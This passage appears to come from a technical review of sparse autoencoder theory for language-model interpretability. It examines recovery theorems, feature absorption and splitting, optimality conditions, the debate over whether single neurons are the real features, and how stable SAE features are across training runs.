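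In another of their examples, the encoder makes no error. The atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the true code is (0.5, 1.0, 0.8). The last two features mostly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns (0.5, 0.2, 0) and rebuilds the activation perfectly, but the second feature, which is the strongest in the true code, now appears weaker than the first. A better encoder would not help, because (0.5, 0.2, 0) is the sparsest non-negative code.

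Cui and colleagues also state that the true dictionary minimises the loss at any level of sparsity if the atoms form opposite pairs or polygons. This is correct for opposite pairs but not for three atoms at 120 degrees to each other, at least with ReLU. With the true dictionary, the SAE reconstructs an equal mixture of two features at half its size. Making all the atoms slightly longer reduces the error on such mixtures in proportion to the change in length, while the error it adds to activations with one feature grows only with the square of that change. So slightly longer atoms give a lower loss if equal or nearly equal mixtures ever occur.

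The theorem for rare features is sound, but its assumptions are far from the conditions in which people use SAEs. Suppose there are 4,096 features and 40 are active on average, as in the SAEs of Nelson and colleagues. If the features are independent, the chance that an active feature is the only one active is less than 1 in 10¹⁷. For that chance to be 99%, about 99 in every 100 activations would have to contain no features.

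The condition on angles is also restrictive. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can all be at least 90 degrees apart, which allows four in a plane and 1,536 in 768 dimensions. A network with 768-dimensional activations could not meet this condition with 4,096 features.

For less sparse features, Cui and colleagues propose a loss that gives less weight to dimensions that mix many features. They report that this loss made the latents more interpretable in experiments, but it cannot restore information that the activation no longer contains.

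### Zero loss without a single true feature

Even when features occur one at a time, a dictionary other than the true one may fit just as well. Suppose four features have the atoms (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A ReLU SAE whose four latents point halfway between neighbouring atoms reconstructs every activation exactly. For example, the activation (1, 0) activates the two nearest latents at about 0.71 each, and their vertical components cancel in the reconstruction. Each latent responds to two features, and none matches a true feature.

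This is a counterexample to another theorem of Cui and colleagues, which states that the true dictionary is the only minimiser of the loss when there are as many latents as features. The four atoms satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but the rotated dictionary also has zero loss.

Tang and colleagues describe the whole set of such solutions for SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights. They replace the loss with an approximation that counts only inputs with one active feature. The approximate loss is zero if and only if every true atom a survives encoding and decoding:

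a = Dσ(Ea)

An SAE with more latents than features usually has many ways to satisfy this condition for all the atoms at once. In one of their synthetic tests, with four known features, the loss was close to zero even though the learned directions matched none of those features.

Their theorem in favour of the true dictionary is much weaker. It shows that the true dictionary's approximate loss is at most n²μ² times the loss of an SAE that always outputs zero, where n is the number of atoms and μ is the dictionary's mutual coherence. This guarantee is useful only if μ is far below 1/n. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the Welch bound makes μ at least 0.0325, so the theorem's upper limit on the approximate loss is at least 17,700 times the loss of the SAE that outputs zero.

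The approximation has a similar limit. Its error is at most C times the square of the average number of active features, where C is the largest squared reconstruction error on any input. With an average of one active feature, the bound equals C, which is too loose to be useful. With an average of 0.1, it is 1% of C.

A TopK SAE with k = 1 avoids both problems when every activation contains one feature. Each atom has a larger inner product with itself than with any other atom, so the true dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly, however much the atoms overlap. The rotated dictionary fails because it needs two latents for each activation. Limiting the number of active latents can therefore rule out false solutions, but this requires knowing the right limit.

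### A training algorithm that finds the atoms

A theorem about the lowest loss leaves open whether training reaches it. Chen and colleagues prove a result about the training steps themselves, for activations that are non-negative combinations of true atoms. They scale every code to length 1 and impose three conditions on the codes:

- H1, sparsity: no activation contains more than a fixed number of features.
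- H2, non-degeneracy: when a feature is active, its coefficient is not too small on average.
- H3, low co-occurrence: among inputs with one feature, the share that also have any particular other feature is far below 1/√n.

The atoms must also be nearly orthogonal. Chen and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the data essentially determine the dictionary, even when the number of features is unknown. Any other dictionary that meets the same conditions either approximately matches the true one or splits some of the true features into several pieces.

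Intuitively, the average of all activations that contain "French" points almost exactly along the French atom, because that atom contributes to every one of them and any other atom contributes to only a small share. The proof similarly shows that suitable combinations of activations isolate each atom.

H3 is hard to satisfy with common features. If two features are independent, the share of one feature's inputs that contain the other equals the other's overall frequency, and H3 requires that share to be far below 1/√n. With 4,096 features, 1/√n is 1/64, or 1.6%, so every independent feature has to be active on far fewer than 1.6% of inputs. With 40 active features per input, the average frequency is already 1.0%, and a feature such as "is written in English" could be active on most inputs.

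Chen and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic data with 256 features in 48 dimensions, where the limit, 1/√n, is 6.3%. The share of features that the SAEs recovered dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached this limit.

Their algorithm, bias adaptation, adjusts the bias b in each latent σ(w · h + b) until the latent is active on a chosen share of inputs. This controls sparsity without an L1 penalty or a TopK rule. The version for language models divides the latents into groups with different target activation rates, so that some groups can learn common features and others rare ones.

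The recovery theorem covers a simpler version with one group and a fixed bias. A negative bias makes a latent respond mainly to the activations closest to its direction. Each training step then moves w towards a weighted average of those activations. If a latent starts with an unusually large overlap with the French atom, activations from French texts are over-represented among those it responds to, so the average pulls it further towards that atom. With enough random latents, every atom has at least one that starts close enough. The theorem states that, with high probability, every atom then has a nearly parallel latent after a constant number of steps.

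"Enough" is a very large number. The required number of latents is at least about

n · (1/p)^(1/s²)

where p is the target rate and s is roughly the size of a feature's larger coefficients. If three equally strong features are active at a time, 1/s² is 3, and the theorem requires p to be below about n^(−2/3). For 4,096 features, that is a rate of 1/256, which gives about 70 billion latents. For 40 equally strong features, the same formula gives more than 10⁷⁵.

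In simulations, a few latents per feature were enough. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference from the theorem to an assumption that makes the decoder's output negligibly small, so that latents train independently. In a normal SAE, once one latent has learned a feature, the decoder reproduces it and the error no longer contains it. This pushes other latents towards features that are still missing. The theorem leaves out this interaction, which seems to be a large part of why SAEs work at a practical size.

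The theorem also assumes that the atoms are random Gaussian vectors and that all features have roughly similar frequencies. When Chen and colleagues made half of the synthetic features less than 30% as common as the rest, the one-group algorithm recovered far fewer features. An algorithm with several groups recovered more, including a good part of the rarer features even when they were less than 10% as common as the rest. On language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the grouped algorithm matched the best available trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The true atoms of those models are unknown, so this result cannot confirm that the algorithm recovered them.

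### When training produces a linear representation

Zhou and Klindt study an earlier step, the training of the network itself. In their model, sparse hidden variables z, such as the objects in a photograph, generate the input through an invertible function that may be highly non-linear. The label probabilities are a softmax of linear functions of z. The network turns the input into m numbers, and a final linear layer turns these into label scores.

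Let r be the number of independent linear combinations of z that affect the labels. Zhou and Klindt prove that if m is at least r, every network with the lowest possible loss has activations of the form

h = Az + ν(z)

where the final layer ignores ν(z). With enough dimensions, the best network reproduces the true label probabilities. Its scores must therefore equal the true scores, up to a constant that the softmax ignores, and those are linear in z. Everything in the activation that can affect the label has to be linear too.

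They then assume that the labels depend on z only through A*z, where the matrix A* has a spark greater than 2k, the condition for unique k-sparse codes. The learned matrix A has the same spark because both matrices map to zero exactly the changes in z that leave the label probabilities unchanged, and the spark depends only on which combinations of columns sum to zero. Every k-sparse z therefore has a unique code in the learned representation.

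The angles between atoms in A may differ from those in A*. The network can multiply its activations by any invertible matrix if the final layer undoes the change, so two atoms at right angles in A* could become almost parallel in A. A can therefore keep the spark condition of A* but lose its good restricted isometry constant, and slight noise could then make the codes ambiguous. The theorem also assumes that A is known, but an SAE has to learn it.

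If m is smaller than r, the best network is instead generically non-linear. Zhou and Klindt tested this with r = 8 and m from 2 to 10. When m was below 8, a non-linear encoder always reached a lower loss than a linear one. When m was 8 or more, both came close to the optimum.

The case of too few dimensions could apply to language models. Many have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand dimensions, so the true next-token scores may vary in more independent ways than the final layer can represent. If so, the theorem implies some distortion of the linear structure that SAEs rely on. But it applies directly only to the layer just before the final linear map, and researchers often train SAEs on earlier layers.

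### A test for atomic features

The other recovery theorems assume that a real network's activations are sparse combinations of fixed directions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, treat this assumption as a hypothesis and derive predictions from it. They assume that a representation has M atoms, with at most K active at once, and that the dictionary preserves enough of the length of sparse codes to make them recoverable. They call the resulting features atomic.

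Their uniqueness theorem, which compares dictionaries of different sizes, assumes that the inputs include a rich variety of codes for every combination of K atoms. No other dictionary that meets the same length condition can then describe every activation exactly with fewer than K active atoms. A dictionary with fewer than M atoms can describe every activation exactly only if it sometimes uses at least 2K of them.

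When K = 1, each activation lies along one true atom, so a smaller dictionary must leave out at least one of the true directions. It can then build an activation in that direction only by combining two or more of its own atoms. For larger K, the proof matches each true atom with a different atom of the rival dictionary, which is always possible if the rival uses fewer than 2K atoms at a time.

Real SAEs are probably much smaller than the full set of atoms, and they only approximate the activations. Peng and colleagues therefore prove what they call the recovery principle. If an SAE's dictionary has m atoms and a loss within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers every true atom whose frequency is at least

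C · T(m)

where T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms after the m most common ones, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. The distribution must include enough inputs where each feature appears without each other feature. The SAE must also use the right number of active latents, K. Peng and colleagues checked their theorems with Lean.

The guarantee may cover only a small part of the dictionary. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms covered grows like √m. Ignoring constants, that is 64 atoms for an SAE with 4,096 latents and about 360 for one with 131,072. The share recovered in the paper's simulations was much larger.

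The principle implies that many features of a small SAE should reappear in all larger ones. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors, one from Google and one from Nvidia. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE.

SAEs trained on different data should also share the features common in both datasets. Between 26% and 59% of the SAE directions matched across five training sets. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%.

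A version of the theorem covers hierarchies such as "animal" and "dog", where the direction of the narrower atom is ambiguous. Peng and colleagues point out that the alternative features are active on exactly the same inputs. They prove that if these families of features are common enough, a large enough SAE finds which inputs activate the parent feature and which activate the child.

In tests of this with known hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, the two largest SAE sizes recovered features best at every level. In one case, the feature for texts that start with "a" became harder to find as the SAEs grew, then returned in the largest ones. This dip seems to have been caused by too strict a limit on active latents, because it disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many as the largest.

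These results make it harder to dismiss SAE features as accidents of dictionary size or training data, but they are weaker evidence that atoms exist. The constant C is unknown, so the theory doesn't predict how many features should persist, and a figure well below 70% would also have fit it. Persistent features could also reflect regularities in text that any good embedding would preserve, whether or not it had a fixed set of atoms. The tests used embeddings of whole texts, and Peng and colleagues name the internal activations of language models as a natural next step.

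### Whether single neurons are the real features

Some researchers also doubt that the network's concepts need untangling. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that the classic examples of superposition were mistakes. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. He presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the number depends on what counts as one job.

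On this view, a neuron that seems to mix unrelated concepts usually started by responding to one concept and came to respond to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Critics were unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

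Later experiments by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supply some of the missing evidence. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, its loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They still found some polysemantic neurons, which have several unrelated roles.

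Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't rule out a neuron contributing unrelated concepts on different occasions.

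Zhou and Klindt give conditions under which each neuron would match a single feature exactly. The network must have as many neurons as features, the activations must be non-negative, and among the networks with the lowest loss, training must favour the one with the smallest activations. But the neurons in these Qwen and Llama models can have negative activations, so the theorem doesn't explain the new findings.

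Interpretable neurons are compatible with the linear model behind SAEs. Each neuron adds a fixed direction, multiplied by its activation, to the vector that later layers take as input. Apart from the contributions of other components, that vector is therefore a linear combination of known directions, and a deep network has many more neurons than the vector has dimensions.

This combination may not be sparse enough for the uniqueness theorems. A model with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons has 36,864 neurons. If 7.8% of them matter for a given input, as in the experiment of Tigges and colleagues, about 2,900 atoms are active. In 768 dimensions, the spark condition allows at most 384. No method could be guaranteed to recover the neurons' activations from the vector, but researchers can read those activations directly. They would still need to show that their descriptions of the neurons are right,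 and recovery theorems don't cover that.

Researchers still disagree about superposition. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe neurons as polysemantic, each contributing to several features in ways that depend on the context. There is also a theoretical reason to expect superposition if features are rare enough. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, analyse a toy network with m hidden dimensions and a cubic activation function. If there are more than m³ features and each is active with a probability of at most about 1/m³, overlapping atoms reduce the loss by about m² times as much as atoms at right angles, ignoring constants. For 100 dimensions, that is a factor of 10,000, but only if each feature is active on at most about one input in a million.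 The result also shows only what would lower the loss in such a network.

### Features that are not single directions

Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. A network could represent the time of day as a point on a circle, for example, so that 23:00 and 01:00 are close together. Three atoms 120 degrees apart can rebuild every point on the circle exactly, using the two nearest atoms each time. Rotating all three by any angle works equally well, so the activations don't determine the atoms. Each resulting latent would stand for a time of day that has no special role in the network.

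The atomic theory excludes this case by assumption, because some two-feature codes are not unique when three atoms lie in one plane. Peng and colleagues cite several studies, including Engels et al. (2025), that found curved or multi-dimensional structure in real networks, but they argue that these findings are consistent with atoms. Activations can trace a curve if several atoms with unrelated directions tend to be active in a coordinated way. In their own SAEs, small sets of features reproduced curves for dates and colour codes.

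This shows that atoms can describe a curve, but not that the network builds the curve from them. An SAE with enough latents can approximate any smooth curve with short segments, even if the network treats the curve as one continuous quantity. Testing whether the network uses the segments or the continuous quantity would require moving the activation along the curve and measuring how later layers respond.

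## How the training objective shapes the features it finds

The recovery theorems assume that a network has true features and establish whether an SAE finds them. Other theorems don't need this assumption. They describe what a dictionary must look like if it minimises the training loss, whatever the data are. If minimising the loss always produces a certain pattern, finding that pattern in an SAE reveals little about the network.

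### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one broad latent in a smaller SAE. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that detect the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. For the letter L, one SAE had two latents, one for lowercase "l" and one for capital "L". This split does little harm because a user can easily find both latents.

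Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE for the same model, one latent seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (1 is perfect). It fired on most such words but not on "short", where a second latent specific to that word fired instead. The second latent's atom had only about a fifth of the main latent's cosine similarity with the "starts with S" direction, but the second latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of that direction.

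Switching off the "short" latent made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from that latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So the model represented that "short" starts with S, and the gap was only in the SAE's description. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines absorption by such gaps, where the latent for a general concept is off for some share of the inputs that belong to a more specific one.

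The sparsity penalty favors these gaps, in which a latent stays off even though its feature is present. Suppose the features "starts with S" and "short" have orthogonal atoms f₁ and f₂ of length 1, and the activation for the word "short" is f₁ + f₂. With one latent for each feature, the code is (1, 1) and the L1 penalty is 2. If the second atom is f₁ + f₂ instead, the second latent can reconstruct the activation alone, with code (0, 1) and a penalty of 1. An encoder row of f₁ − f₂ turns the first latent off for "short" but keeps it on for other S words.

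Chanin and colleagues prove that this change, even when partial, keeps the reconstruction perfect and lowers the penalty. The new atom in their proof has length √2, which makes the saving look larger than it would be in an SAE whose atoms all have length 1. With an atom of length 1, the coefficient for "short" is √2, or about 1.41, still well below 2.

The proof compares losses and doesn't show that training reaches the absorbed solution, but training did reach it in simulations. An SAE with four latents recovered four independent features perfectly. When one feature could appear only together with another, the second feature's latent stopped firing when both were present. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

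A strong penalty can also favour the general feature over the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study k related features that are active together, such as "apple" and "banana". Each has the atom v + αr, where v is a shared "fruit" direction and r is a direction of its own, at right angles to the others. The penalty is λ for each active latent, whatever its strength. Separate latents rebuild the activation exactly at a cost of λk. A single "fruit" latent costs λ plus a squared error of α²k, so it is cheaper when λ is above

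α²k / (k − 1)

With α² = 0.25, this threshold is 0.5 for two fruits and about 0.31 for five. Zhang and colleagues also call this outcome absorption, but say it differs from what Chanin and colleagues measured. The formula matched all 30 of their synthetic settings to within 15%, but that check compared the same two losses as the formula, so it mostly confirms the algebra. When they trained TopK SAEs, the switch happened about where the formula predicts in 12 of 16 settings.

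### A condition that every optimal dictionary meets

Dorrell (2026) derives a more general constraint in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*. The objective is the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, with atoms of length 1, non-negative codes and a bias. There is no encoder and each activation gets its optimal code, so the result describes an ideal that a real SAE only approximates.

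For each activation, divide every coefficient by its average over the data and subtract 1. A latent that is off then has the value −1, and one at its average strength has the value 0. Now choose a latent d and keep only the activations for which it is off. The condition is that the vector of negative cosines between d's atom and all the atoms,

(−cos θ_d1, −cos θ_d2, …, −cos θ_dn),

must lie in the convex hull of these normalised codes, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If it lies outside, some small change to the dictionary and codes lowers the loss.

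For two latents, "animal" and "dog", let θ be the angle between their atoms. The condition then requires 1 − cos θ to lie between the smallest and largest values that the "dog" coefficient, divided by its overall average, takes when "animal" is off. If every text that activates "dog" also activates "animal", both values are 0, so cos θ must be 1 and the two atoms must be identical.

The reason is the ambiguity of the "dog" atom described earlier. If a small multiple ε of the "animal" atom is added to "dog", lowering the "animal" coefficient can offset the change. Under an L1 penalty, this lowers the total penalty unless the two atoms are identical. The penalty on "animal" falls by ε per unit of the "dog" coefficient. Adding the multiple also lengthens the "dog" atom by about ε cos θ, so scaling it back to length 1 raises the "dog" coefficient by that much per unit. The total penalty therefore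 falls by about ε(1 − cos θ) per unit.

So an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that turns on only while another is on. Splitting and absorption both avoid this. With splitting, the dictionary has a latent for each kind of animal and none for animals in general. With absorption, it has a "dog" latent and an "animal" latent that covers only the other animals. In both cases the latents become mutually exclusive. Dorrell shows that mutually exclusive latents with orthogonal atoms meet the condition if all of them are sometimes off together. Mutually exclusive latents also meet it, whatever the angles between their atoms, if for every latent the others together are active at most half the time.

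A few tokens where the specific feature is on without the general one are enough to satisfy the two-latent condition. For example, if "dog" is on for 1% of tokens with a strength of 5, its average coefficient is 0.05. If its atom is also orthogonal to the "animal" atom, the condition holds once a single token has a "dog" coefficient of at least 0.05 with "animal" off. Satisfying the condition doesn't rule out absorption, however. In one simulation by Chanin and colleagues, the specific feature appeared without the general one in 5% of cases, enough to satisfy the condition, but the general latent's activation still dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 whenever both features were present.

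### What the dictionary leaves out

Dorrell derives a similar condition for the residual, the part of each activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct. A concept can stay in the residual if it varies widely while each latent is off, but one that appears only when some latent is on has to affect that latent's atom.

Suppose that "dog" has a latent and "labrador" doesn't, that half of all dogs in the data are labradors, and that most tokens mention no dogs. Let the activation be f₁ for other dogs and f₁ + f₂ for labradors, with f₁ and f₂ at right angles. With a very small penalty, the best single atom for both groups points along f₁ + 0.62f₂. The learned "dog" direction is therefore partly a labrador direction, even though f₁ and f₂ are at right angles. It would tilt less toward f₂ if the data contained fewer labradors. With a stronger penalty, the dictionary can leave more of the activation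 in the residual.

### Where splitting ends

Under this objective, feature splitting does not stop at the network's basic concepts as the dictionary grows. If two atoms together reconstruct an activation, a new atom pointing straight from the bias to that activation can do the same with a smaller total coefficient, because a straight line is shorter than a route with a bend. With unlimited latents, the best dictionary therefore needs only one latent for each activation. Two activations can share a latent only if they lie on the same ray from the bias.

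The earlier example used three atoms 120 degrees apart to reconstruct a circle representing the time of day. Halfway between two atoms, the code needs a coefficient of 1 on each, for a penalty of 2. An atom pointing directly at that time would reduce the penalty to 1. Each added atom can lower the penalty in this way, even though the circle has no natural divisions. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a related problem in which an SAE has a latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". The combined latent gives the same reconstruction with fewer active latents.

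The penalty strength limits splitting, since activations within a distance λ of the bias need no latent. Dorrell also shows that if a dictionary is locally optimal and every residual is at most λ long, no dictionary of any size has a lower loss. Reaching that point on real text could take nearly as many latents as there are activations, because few activations lie on exactly the same ray. Peng and colleagues saw many features persist in SAEs with at most 131,072 latents, so their result doesn't conflict with this limit. But the limit means that researchers can't use an SAE's size to count a network's concepts.

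The case of one-dimensional data also explains why some frequently active latents come in pairs with nearly opposite atoms. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, a high rate for a method that aims at sparsity. Most of those that fire on more than 30% form such pairs.

With a very small penalty, the best code for a single number minimises the sum of the distances between its values and the bias, so the bias is their median. The median of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 is 0, and no value lies below it, so one latent is enough. The median of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2, and non-negative codes need one latent for the values above it and another for those below. The distances then sum to 6, compared with 10 for a bias of 0 and a single latent. In general, the best code uses one latent if the number is at its minimum more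 than half the time, and otherwise two with opposite atoms. Neither latent in such a pair can be on more than half the time, which matches what Sun and colleagues found.

### Where training can get stuck

Training may not reach an optimal dictionary. Tang and colleagues prove that their approximate loss, which counts only inputs with one active feature, is piecewise biconvex. As long as the same features activate the same latents, the loss is convex in the encoder or the decoder when the other is fixed. It is generally not convex in both together, so training can reach a point where lowering the loss requires changing both at once.

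One example has two features, whose activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a TopK SAE with two latents and k = 1. The first latent has encoder weights (1, 1) and the atom (1/2, 1/2). The second is dead, with all its weights at zero. Both features activate the first latent with strength 1, so the SAE reconstructs each as (1/2, 1/2). The squared error is 1/2 for each feature, for a total loss of 1. Giving each feature its own latent would reduce the loss to 0.

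Gradient descent cannot leave this point. The encoder gives both features the same code, so the best decoder output is their average. With that decoder, a coefficient of 1 fits both features best. Small changes to the dead latent have no effect, because TopK still selects the first latent.

Tang and colleagues state that a similar trap exists for every grouping of features into shared latents that an encoder can produce. This claim is too strong, because their example works only if both features count equally in the loss. If the first counts twice as much, improving the decoder and then the encoder changes the first latent's responses to the two features from (1, 1) to (1.2, 0.6), and a second round changes them to (1.27, 0.32). The latent ends up responding only to the first feature. If the other latent stays dead, the SAE never learns the second feature and the loss is still 1, but no latent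 mixes the two features. Restarting dead latents is a common remedy, and the final loss was lower when Tang and colleagues did this in an SAE with 131,072 latents for Llama 3.1 8B.

They also prove that if an encoder can give all breeds of dog one shared latent, then another encoder can show absorption, where one breed gets its own latent and the shared one covers the rest. The proof weakens the shared latent until the breed that activates it least falls below the threshold, then adds a latent for that breed. This shows that absorption is possible, but not that training favors it, so the calculation by Chanin and colleagues explains more.

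Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring to narrow down the many solutions that fit equally well. It adds a penalty that pulls some latents towards directions the user already knows. They tested it on synthetic data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, using 100 of the true features as anchors. They counted a non-anchor feature as recovered if a latent matched it with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Anchoring raised the recovery rate of a TopK SAE from 84.9% to 87.6%, and that of a BatchTopK variant from 84.8% to 89.4%. A ReLU SAE recovered none of these features with or without anchors.

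Lowering k improved recovery more than anchoring did. Without anchors, a TopK SAE recovered every feature with k = 32, compared with 86.7% with k = 128. Another table reports that anchoring raised a ReLU SAE's recovery to 100%, but the average best match was only 0.436, so that figure can't be based on the 0.95 threshold.

On real data the user has to supply the anchors. Tang and colleagues averaged the image embeddings that the vision model CLIP produced for labelled photographs in each class, and used 30 of these averages as anchors. The share of class averages with a matching latent rose from 0% to about 24%, though some of this gain may arise because averages for similar classes resemble each other. The method also can't help much with unlabelled concepts, which may be the ones a researcher most wants to find.

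### Testing a trained SAE

Dorrell's condition is easy to check on a trained SAE. Dorrell tested it on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with a large collection of English web pages. About 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of the 65,024 test tokens, and none of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition.

Dorrell then applied the same SAE to other layers of the model, on the same text:

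| Layer | Share of variance not explained | Pairs that violate the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

English Wikipedia, which resembles the training data, produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. One latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French pages, it fires so widely that it is active whenever a latent for words like "as" and "like" is active, so the second latent appears nested inside the first. On English text, the latents that appear nested this way almost always fire without the foreign-word latent.

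A larger version of the test compares one latent with up to 100 others at once. No latents failed it on French or German, but 2 of 25 failed on general code and 3 of 25 on Python. Dorrell chose the latents closest to failing and didn't search every combination. The residual condition held on English, French and German text but also failed on code, though only slightly for the main SAE.

These results fit the theory, but the test is not very sensitive. At layers 7 and 9 the SAE left about twice as much variance unexplained as at layer 8, yet no pair failed. Ordinary reconstruction error would have revealed the mismatch sooner. The absence of violations on the training data also applies only to common latents. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% of tokens still produced none, but a latent for a single word like "short" usually fires less often than that. Unlike reconstruction error, the test identifies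 the latents whose relationship has changed. One latent in a violating pair responds to islands and beaches in English text but fires inside runs of indentation in Python code, where its English label would be misleading.

### What an odd feature reveals

Experiments on the dense pairs separate the effects of the objective from those of the network. Sun and colleagues removed the directions that the dense latents span from Gemma 2 2B's activations, then trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had very few dense latents. Removing the directions of the same number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect, so the dense signals come from the network. Their division into opposite pairs comes from the requirement that codes be nonnegative. According to Dorrell, the pairs disappear when an SAE allows both signs.

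Some of these signals also have a clear role. Several track a token's distance from the start of its sentence or paragraph. Another pair closely tracks the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions, and removing the pair's direction changes that uncertainty.

A latent's inactivity is much weaker evidence about the network. The "starts with S" latent didn't activate on "short" although the model used the information, and an SAE without a general "animal" latent doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. If a developer monitors a "deception" latent, its inactivity could mean there is no deception, or that a more specific latent is activating instead. Checking requires a method that doesn't rely on the latent, such as training a probe on labelled examples and then intervening to see whether the model uses what the probe finds.

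Other oddities may come from the network. Sun and colleagues found pairs of latents whose meaning seems to change from one text to the next. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They pushed the model's activations towards one side of the pair and asked a second model which side the resulting text resembled. The answer was unclear 4% of the time with examples from the same text, but 71% of the time with examples from other texts. They can't rule out that the pairs have a general meaning that is hard to put into words. If they don't, no fixed label for these latents would be right, however well the SAE was trained.

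## Stability across training runs and the limits of a one-pass encoder

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) also depend on its random initial weights, which are unrelated to the network or the text. A researcher can find out how much this matters by training a second SAE on the same activations, with different random initial weights, and comparing the two.

### What agreement between runs can show

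If the activations determine a single dictionary and training finds it, every run ends with the same atoms. So when two runs disagree, at least one has missed the true features. Agreement proves much less, because two runs can make the same mistake. For example, retraining doesn't help separate two features that always occur together, and the L1 penalty pushes every run towards absorption.

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, compared how closely SAEs from different training runs matched each other with how closely they matched the true features. Their synthetic data had 100 known features in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time. They trained ten SAEs of each type, found the best one-to-one matching of atoms, and averaged the cosine similarities of the matched pairs. Matryoshka SAEs train a few nested groups of latents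 to each reconstruct the activation on their own. Ordered SAEs do this for the first latent, the first two, the first three, and so on through the full set.

| Type of SAE | Agreement between runs | Agreement with the true atoms |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The plain TopK SAEs agreed with each other more than the Matryoshka SAEs did, but were no closer to the true atoms. They also resembled each other more than they resembled the true atoms. If the errors of different runs were unrelated, two runs would be expected to resemble each other less than they resemble the true atoms, because a comparison between them includes the errors of both. The ordered SAEs fit that pattern, since 0.81 squared is 0.66, the value that unrelated errors of equal size would give. The plain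 SAEs therefore seem to make some of the same mistakes in every run.

Ordered SAEs had a smaller advantage on a real model, Gemma 2 2B. Their first latents were more stable than those of the Matryoshka SAEs, but their average stability was lower.

### How much trained SAEs agree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The SAEs shared only 30% of their features. They saw this dependence on the seed in three language models, two datasets and several types of SAE. It was stronger for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at equal sparsity. They concluded that an SAE is a useful way to decompose activations, not a universal list of the features a model uses.

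Song and colleagues are more optimistic. Their measure, PW-MCC, matches the atoms of two dictionaries one to one and averages the absolute cosine similarities of the matched pairs. TopK SAEs scored about 0.80 on language-model activations, and pairs of dictionaries with higher scores had features with more similar text descriptions. On synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, the similarity to the true atoms was 0.97 for TopK SAEs and 0.63 for standard SAEs. By a rough calculation, two random dictionaries of that size would score about 0.6 in so few dimensions, so 0.63 is close to chance.

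The figures of 30% and 0.80 can be reconciled because an average also counts partial matches. If 30% of the atoms matched exactly and the rest were 45 degrees apart, the average would still be about 0.80. SAE size may also contribute to the difference, since Song and colleagues found that consistency depends on how frequent a feature is, and a very large SAE can represent many rare features. Neither averaging nor size explains why the two papers disagree about whether TopK makes SAEs more or less stable. Differences in training could be responsible, since Nelson and colleagues report that stability depends heavily on the training recipe.

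### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

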